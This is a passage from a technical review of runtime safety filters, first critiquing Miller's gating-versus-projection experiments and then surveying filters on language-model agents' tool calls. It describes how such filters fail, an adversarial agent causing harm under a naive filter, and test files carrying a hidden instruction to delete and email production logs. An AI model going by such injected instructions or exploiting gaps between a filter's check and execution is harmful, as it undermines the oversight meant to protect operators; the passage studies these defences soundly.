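| Projection | 0.832 (0.815 to 0.847) | 12.74 (11.61 to 13.77) |

Both filters lowered the violation rate, and the differences are far too large to be chance. Gating led to fewer violations than projection and required less intervention, so these results don't support choosing projection. Miller argues that projection gives smoother control, but he reports no measure of smoothness. He also describes the results as a Pareto frontier, meaning that a designer can reduce violations only by accepting more intervention. This is true of gating compared with no filter, but not of gating compared with projection.

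### One run in thirty

The mean violation rate of 0.033 comes from one run that broke a constraint at every step, while the other 29 runs never broke one. The standard deviation between runs is 0.1826, which is possible with this mean only if the violations were distributed that way. The rate therefore doesn't mean that a typical run broke a constraint about once every 30 steps.

Miller's significance test confirms this. It compares every gated run with every unfiltered run, 900 pairs in all, and counts the pairs in which the gated run has the higher violation rate, with ties counting as half. The count is 15, which is what a single gated run would contribute if it tied with all 30 unfiltered runs.

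So in each run the gate either worked completely or failed completely. One failure in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, by an exact binomial calculation. Miller does not discuss the failed run. One possible cause is that two vessels started too close together and the fallback, which stops vessels, could not separate them.

### A baseline that always fails

All 30 unfiltered runs broke a constraint at every step. This baseline makes it easy to show an improvement, because the violation rate can only fall. The measure also makes a large group look worse than its individual members, because a step counts as a violation if even one agent breaks a constraint. If ten agents each broke a constraint in 20% of steps, independently of one another, at least one would do so in 89% of steps.

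The baseline is a bigger problem for the stability half of the hypothesis. Testing whether a filter destabilises a system requires a system that is stable without it. Miller does not report whether the unfiltered agents reached a destination or settled into any steady behaviour, so it is unclear whether they were stable to begin with.

The baseline also raises a doubt about the gate's success. If the policies proposed inadmissible actions at every step, the gate executed the fallback every time, and the agents may have stopped or loitered for the whole run. A group that stands still at a safe distance has a violation rate of zero but gets nothing done, like the two robots in the doorway. Alternatively, a few early fallbacks may have moved the agents into states where the policies proposed admissible actions. The share of steps in which the gate intervened would distinguish these cases, but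 Miller does not report it. The mean correction under gating was about four-fifths of that under projection, which suggests that the gate intervened often.

### Why projection left most violations in place

Miller's definition requires a filter to always execute an admissible action, but the filter in the study broke constraints in 83% of steps. He attributes these violations to solver approximations, constraints that couple several agents, and admissible sets that are not convex. All three explanations are plausible, but the results do not show how much each contributed.

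Even a small solver error could matter, because a projected action lies on the edge of the admissible set, where a rounding error of one part in a million may count as a violation. A full stop is often well inside the set, where the same error would not cause a violation. Miller planned to record by how much the agents broke each constraint, which would distinguish rounding errors from near-collisions, but he doesn't report those figures.

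Coupled constraints would cause violations if each agent's filter checked only that agent's action. Miller planned to compare decentralised filters with a central one, but he reports only one overall violation rate for projection.

Even a central filter can have no admissible action available. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) warns of this for a layer that projects the joint action of several agents. The layer can loosen its constraints for a penalty, which is high enough that it does so only when no joint action satisfies them all. Miller's operator should use its fallback in such states, but he does not report how often they occurred, and his description of the projection mode does not mention a fallback.

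For safety-critical uses, he proposes a hybrid of projection and fallback, which is close to the operator he originally defined but did not test as a whole. A simple hybrid would check the projected action again and execute the fallback if the action still broke a constraint. Since the gate's fallback prevented all violations in 29 of 30 runs, the hybrid would probably prevent most violations too. But if 83% of projected actions still failed the check, the hybrid would execute the fallback in most steps and behave much like the gate.

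### What the theorem assumes

Miller also gives a mathematical argument for stability. He assumes that the admissible set is non-empty and compact (closed and bounded), that the policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L_\pi$, and that the projection is non-expansive. If a sensor error then changes the observation from $y$ to $y'$, the executed action changes by at most

$$\lVert a-a'\rVert \le L_\pi\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

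This compares two observations of the *same* state, so it does not cover how the admissible set moves as the state changes. Non-expansiveness has the same limitation.

He then considers the correction $\delta_t = \lVert a_t-d_t\rVert$. Let $x_{t+1}$ be the next state with the filter and $\tilde x_{t+1}$ the next state without it, both starting from the same $x_t$. If the next state changes by at most $L_f$ times a change in the action, then

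$$\lVert x_{t+1}-\tilde x_{t+1}\rVert \le L_f\,\delta_t$$

Miller correctly adds that the diameter of the action space limits $\delta_t$, but the same limit would apply to a filter that picked actions at random.

The inequality covers one step. To extend it to many steps, Miller assumes that the dynamics are stable under bounded changes in input, which is most of what he would need to prove. The doubling system from the section on Lipschitz continuity meets all three conditions of the theorem and still diverges when it starts at 1.1.

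The theorem also applies poorly to the experiment. It assumes a convex admissible set, and Miller gives non-convex sets as one reason for the violations. It does not cover gating, which produced nearly all of the safety improvement, because a gate's output jumps when it switches between the policy and the fallback. Eslami and Yu leave to future work both the conditions under which controller switching preserves stability and the case of several interacting agents.

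### The missing stability measurements

Miller planned to measure stability directly. The table sets his plans against the four meanings of "not destabilising" from the start of this report.

| Meaning | Planned measurement | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories stay bounded | Distance between filtered and unfiltered runs from the same start | None |
| Agents converge to their goals | None for the main simulation | None |
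| Disturbances do not grow | Change in trajectory when observations are noisy | None |
| Agents do not block one another | Frequency of deadlock | None |

Miller also planned to report collision rates, computing times, the effect of attacks on the sensors, and whether successive corrections were correlated, which would reveal oscillation, but the results include none of these figures. He states that he saw no divergence or oscillation in the trajectories and concludes that the results strongly support his hypothesis. They do support the claim about violations, but the only evidence for stability is his statement and an average correction, which could be the same for agents that reach their destinations and agents that are stuck.

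Other researchers may be able to fill this gap, because Miller has published his code, configurations and random seeds. His system also links its log entries cryptographically, so later tampering would show.

### Federated training

A second experiment used federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model on their own data and exchange only model updates. Over 20 rounds, the norm (overall size) of the shared model's parameters fell from 0.341 to about 0.011. On a set of benchmark states, the filtered actions broke no constraints, their mean variance across rounds was 0.0123, and the mean correction was 0.033.

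Miller concludes that the filter does not disturb training and makes the executed actions more consistent. But he switched it on only to evaluate the models, so it could not have affected training. He also gives no variance for the unfiltered actions, so there is nothing to compare 0.0123 with. The shrinking model could also explain the consistency, because a network whose parameters are all close to zero outputs nearly the same action in every state, with or without a filter. Miller planned to include malicious clients too, but reports no results for them.

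### What changed in the peer-reviewed version

In the journal version of *Controlled Agentic AI Systems*, Miller is more open about the gap between definition and result. He adds a passage after the definition acknowledging that a real filter may only approximate the admissible set. He now asks readers to interpret the results as a reduction in violations rather than strict compliance, and he calls the mismatch between the definition and the rate of 0.832 "a central finding". He also adds partial observability to his list of causes and stresses that all the evidence comes from simulation.

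The stability evidence did not improve. A new metrics table lists action variance as the measure of stability, although deadlocked agents can have zero variance. Results on collisions, deadlock and noisy observations are still missing.

The journal article summarises the findings less accurately than the preprint. The preprint's abstract correctly credits gating with near-complete compliance. The journal abstract claims that projection "consistently outperforms approval-only strategies", and the conclusion also says projection best balances compliance and intervention. The article's tables show the opposite on both measures, as does the caption of its chart of violation rates. An engineer who relied on the journal abstract would choose projection, which violated constraints in 83% of steps, over gating, which violated them in 3%.

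## Filters on the tool calls of language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as reading a file, sending an email or deploying software. Filters on these calls mostly gate or mask them, because a filter can make a vessel turn a little less or a robot drive a little slower, but it can't scale down an action like deleting a database. An engineer could define a distance between calls, but the nearest permitted call might not advance the agent's task.

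File systems and web shops also have no equations of motion, so the filter needs another way to predict the effects of a call. When the filter refuses a call, the agent usually receives an error message and proposes another. This creates a feedback loop between the filter and the agent, in which the agent keeps proposing calls while the outside world may stay the same.

Suppose each proposed call has a 0.9 probability of being forbidden, independently of earlier proposals. The filter then refuses nine proposals on average before it passes one. If the software halts the agent after four refusals in a row, the agent has a 66% chance of being halted before its first call. The violation rate is zero whether the filter keeps refusing indefinitely or the software halts the agent early.

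### Where the filter's model comes from

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a predictive filter by trial and error in a simulator. Their filter, ReGuard, is a language model with one billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. The simulator supplies a failure margin $\ell$, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle for a car and the money left in the budget for a shopping agent. From the text record $z$, ReGuard learns to estimate

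$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

For each proposed action, the filter estimates the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure afterwards. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If the estimate is positive, the filter passes the action. Otherwise, it executes a fallback that it learned in the same training as the estimate.

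In the driving test, the agent steers a simulated car around obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on. With the fallback policy in control throughout, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A policy trained on the simulator's exact state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five general-purpose models without special training, succeeded in 39.5%.

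Pandya and colleagues then applied ReGuard to three other language models and compared it with a filter that checks only whether the next action causes a failure, and stops the simulation if it predicts one. This simpler filter had the lowest failure rate, but no more runs reached the goal than without a filter, and a real car at speed cannot be stopped instantly the way a simulation can. Giving this filter a good recovery policy barely helped, because it intervened too late for recovery, like the filter that let a car drive to within 2 m of a wall. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

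ReGuard does not guarantee safety. It detected the danger in only 56% of cases where an action led to a state from which its own fallback failed to recover. The shopping test, in which the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart below $50, used only eight carts, too few to support a strong conclusion. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five.

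Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, build a model of an agent from its logs. An engineer picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write access" and "an irreversible call has happened". These facts replace the whole transcript, so the model has a finite number of states. For each state and type of call, the engineer lists the states that could follow, and the logs show how often each one followed.

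Since frequencies in logs are only estimates, the method considers every set of probabilities $q$ that the logs cannot rule out. It then computes a bound $\bar V_k(s)$ on the chance of harm within $k$ calls:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

Here $D(s)$ contains the permitted calls and $C(s,a)$ contains the possible probabilities. The calculation starts from $\bar V_0$, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. An algorithm removes calls from $D$ until the bound at the start of the task is within a chosen budget, such as 5%. A filter that meets the budget always exists because halting is always permitted.

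The uncertainty is larger when there is less data. For example, with 100 combinations of state and call, two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, an outcome that followed 5% of 4,000 logged calls is treated as having a probability of up to 8.2%. If a call has too few logged examples, every outcome on the engineer's list is treated as having a probability of up to 100%.

The certificate guarantees, with the chosen confidence in the logs, that no agent behind the filter can exceed the bound, even one trying to cause harm. The calculation does not depend on the language model, so an operator can replace the model and keep the certificate.

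Baheri and Wei tested filters on an agent's tool calls in a simulated file system, using 4,000 logged episodes in which nothing dangerous had happened. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified a risk of zero, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Their own filter blocked the adversary by forbidding 4.2% of the combinations of state and tool call, and a competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks.

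In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026), the engineer writes the model as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. A human approval produces one mark and a deployment consumes one, so an agent cannot use the same approval twice. The filter cannot control some events, such as test results or outages. An algorithm removes every state from which these events could lead to a forbidden state, and every state from which the task can no longer end. It repeats this until there are no such states left.

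Gu and Zhu's example is an agent that releases software. Once a rollout starts, it finishes by itself, even if an incident freezes all releases in the meantime. Running the algorithm showed that no safe filter could ever permit a deployment, because the filter could not stop a rollout if an incident began partway through. Gu and Zhu therefore split the rollout in two and added a final "publish" step that the filter can refuse. With this change, the filter can permit deployments, and 30 of the model's 32 reachable states are safe.

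### What a refused agent does next

Baheri and Wei's filter blocks a forbidden call and prompts the model again, halting the episode when it has blocked four calls in a row. They tested it with a scripted agent and with three sizes of the open-weights model Qwen2.5, each size at two levels of randomness. The task was to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected directory. In 39 of the 150 episodes for each configuration, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm. The table shows the three language models at their least random setting.

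| Model size | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter | Refusals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

The middle model tended to change the file permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked the change, the model went back to get confirmation, so the filter made it more successful. A filter that halted at the first blocked call would have lost this benefit. The smallest model also began every episode with the forbidden call, but its episodes all ended in a safe halt with the task incomplete. It also failed without the filter, so the filter did not cause its failure.

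Gu and Zhu calculate that a filter that refuses as little as possible in each state can cause more refusals overall than a stricter one. Suppose an agent can finish its task directly or first open a folder that contains an injected instruction. Opening the folder is safe because the filter would refuse the dangerous call in the instruction. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent proposes to open the folder, and $b$ the probability that each call it proposes there is the dangerous one.

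The most permissive safe filter lets the agent into the folder and then refuses the dangerous call as often as necessary. A stricter filter keeps the folder closed. The expected numbers of refusals are

$$\text{permissive: } \frac{ab}{1-b}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, the permissive filter refuses 0.5 proposals on average and the strict one refuses 1. If the injected instruction is more persuasive and $b$ is 0.99, the permissive filter refuses 49.5 and the strict one still refuses 1. If the agent may make only ten proposals, it runs out in 46% of runs with the permissive filter and in 0.1% with the strict one. Similarly, correcting each of the hallway robot's actions as little as possible led to more interventions over the whole trip.

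The least intrusive filter refuses a safe call if the call would lead to a state where $J$, the expected number of further proposals, is higher than it is now. Gu and Zhu prove that no other safe filter that still allows the task to end needs fewer proposals on average.

The rule requires an estimate of what the agent will propose. A wrong estimate cannot make the filter unsafe, because the rule only removes calls from the permissive filter's list, but it can make the agent need many more proposals. Suppose an engineer builds the filter for $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.99$, when the true values are 0.99 and 0.01. The filter then keeps the folder closed, and the agent needs 100 proposals on average, compared with 2 under the permissive filter.

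For the release agent, the rule determines whether to run the software tests or the security scan first. If the agent tends to request deployment prematurely after the tests but before the scan, running the scan first avoids that situation, which is worthwhile if more than 72% of the agent's proposals at that point are premature. At 98%, premature requests cause an average of 24.4 extra refusals with the permissive filter and 1.2 with the least intrusive one.

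All of these averages rest on the assumption that a refusal does not affect the agent's next proposal. The middle Qwen model changed its approach after a refusal, and other agents may repeat the same call or give up. Gu and Zhu's own test does not show how common each reaction is, because a script generated its proposals. The filter prevented every unauthorised deployment and every task was completed, but the script could not get stuck because it always moved on to the next step after a refusal.

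### When the system is already in violation

When a system is already in an unsafe state, some filters will keep refusing whatever action the agent proposes. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. A filter that passes an action only if no overload remains afterwards will refuse the first step of every such recovery.

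Their filter tries each proposal on a shadow copy of the grid, calculates the resulting power flows and compares the overloads before and after. If the filter rejects a proposal, the agent can propose again, up to three times in each of eight steps. The researchers compared four rules using the language model Qwen3-14B, first on three selected scenarios and then on all 24 in their benchmark.

| The filter passes an action if | Recoveries, three scenarios | Recoveries, all 24 |
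|---|---|---|
| No overload remains | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload rises by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No further line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No further line becomes overloaded and no overload grows by more than about 5% | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

Without a filter, the agent recovered in only 1 of 21 runs on the three scenarios, so here a filter improved convergence as well as safety. The second rule often passed an early action that lowered the total overload but left the agent stuck with some remaining. Zhou and colleagues started a predictive controller from one of these states and it cleared every overload, so the grid could still recover from that state. The second rule's disadvantage is much smaller on the full benchmark, where it succeeded in 80% of runs. All 24 scenarios were chosen because a predictive controller could solve them.

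The total overload can fall even when one line becomes more dangerous. For example, if an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one overload almost doubles. The fourth rule blocks this action.

Zhou and colleagues prove that under this rule no further line becomes overloaded, whatever the language model proposes, as long as the shadow copy behaves exactly like the grid. The guarantee is weaker for lines that are already overloaded. The 5% allowance applies at every step, so an overload could grow by about 48% over eight steps.

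They do not guarantee that the overloads disappear. An agent can keep proposing tiny changes that the filter accepts but that achieve nothing. In a second simulation, of energy use in buildings, the model Gemma-3-12B recovered in only 10 of 15 runs. In one scenario the filter accepted all of its proposals, so counting refusals would not have revealed that the agent stopped making progress before the violations were gone.

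### Checking and executing in one step

Suppose two agents share an account that holds 100 and must not go below zero. Each asks to transfer 80. The filter checks the first request against the balance and approves it, then checks and approves the second before the first transfer has gone through. Both transfers then go through, and the balance falls to −60. Unlike the checks on the ten agents that overspent their budget earlier, both checks here used the full shared balance, but it had fallen to 20 by the time the second transfer went through.

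Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, calls a system split if it checks and executes an action in separate steps, and atomic if nothing can happen between the two. His theorem is that no split system can guarantee that every action is admissible when it is executed. A more sophisticated policy or better data would not help, because the state can still change after the check.

The theorem assumes that outside events can change whether an action is admissible, and that the filter can neither delay nor foresee these events. It is a worst-case result and does not show how often such failures occur. Fernandez classes two common tools as split: role-based access control, which grants permissions by user role, and the policy engine Open Policy Agent. An engineer can make the step atomic with, for example, a database transaction or a lock.

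A robot can move between a measurement and its next action. Engineers allow for this with a safety margin, which works because a robot can travel only a limited distance in 50 milliseconds. A single tool call by a language-model agent can empty an account, so a margin works there only if something limits how much other calls can change between the filter's check and the call itself.

A human's approval can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. If a supervisor approves a transfer an hour after the agent requested it, the balance may have changed since the request, and it may change again before the transfer. Fernandez shows that an approved action therefore needs a fresh check, performed atomically with its execution.

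Gu and Zhu's guarantee depends on the same condition. When several agents propose actions at once, the filter has to handle the proposals one at a time, and each approved action must take effect together with the Petri net update. The shadow copy of the power grid has the same weakness, because a test result may no longer apply if a second controller changes the grid after the test.

Atomic checks don't prevent deadlock. Suppose one agent has locked file A and is waiting for file B, while another has locked B and is waiting for A. Both locks were admissible, but neither agent can continue. If an engineer modelled both agents in one Petri net, Gu and Zhu's algorithm could exclude this state, because the algorithm removes states from which the task cannot finish. However, the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

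### Which guarantees carry over

Forward invariance also applies to tool calls if the system model has finitely many states. Gu and Zhu's filter keeps the net out of forbidden states for every sequence of proposals and outside events, and Baheri and Wei prove a probabilistic version of this guarantee for a limited number of calls. Neither proof needs a barrier function or a gradient, because a computer can check the states one by one.

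Lipschitz bounds do not transfer to tool calls, because changes in the action and the state have no natural size. Adding one sentence to a file can change an agent's next call from "read" to "delete". Pandya and colleagues do use a distance, a failure margin measured in metres or dollars, but it applies to outcomes and does not limit how abruptly the agent's calls change.

Convergence guarantees extend to language-model agents only with assumptions about the agent. Gu and Zhu prove that the task ends with probability one if, in every state, the agent has some chance of proposing each permitted action and its proposals depend only on the current state. The task also counts as ended if the agent abandons it or hands it to a human. An agent that keeps proposing the same forbidden call violates the assumption, and no gate can make it finish.

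The invariance proofs apply to the model, so they protect the real system only if the model matches it. Gu and Zhu list ways in which it may not:

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model starts in the right state | It contains an approval that no human gave |
| Each call corresponds to the right action in the model | The software treats deleting the production database as deleting a test copy |
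| The list of forbidden states is complete | It omits leaked passwords |
| Every consequential action passes through the filter | The agent deploys directly from a command line |
| The filter learns of every relevant event | An incident freezes releases, but no one reports it |

Even a correct Petri net tracks only which actions happen, in what order and how often. An email the net permits may still contain a secret, so a separate check has to examine the contents of each call.

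Baheri and Wei's facts can also omit something that matters. Their guarantee requires that, given these facts and the next call, the rest of the transcript does not affect what happens next. They tested this on logs by checking whether the previous state still helped to predict the next one. When they deliberately removed the fact that records confirmation, the test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could examine. Passing such a test does not prove that a set of facts is sufficient.

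They also calculate how much a small error raises the bound on harm. If the transcript can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the bound over $T$ calls grows by up to $T\eta/2$. For ten calls and $\eta = 0.01$, that is five percentage points, which equals the entire risk budget in the file-system test.

None of these experiments measured several language-model agents acting on a shared system, and Fernandez offers a theorem rather than an experiment. The closest case is a test by Pandya and colleagues in which ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model simulating a driver. When ReGuard gave advice only at risky moments, the share of successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so the test measured whether it could persuade the driver. The driver had no filter or competing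 goal of its own, so the two could not deadlock as the robots in the doorway did.
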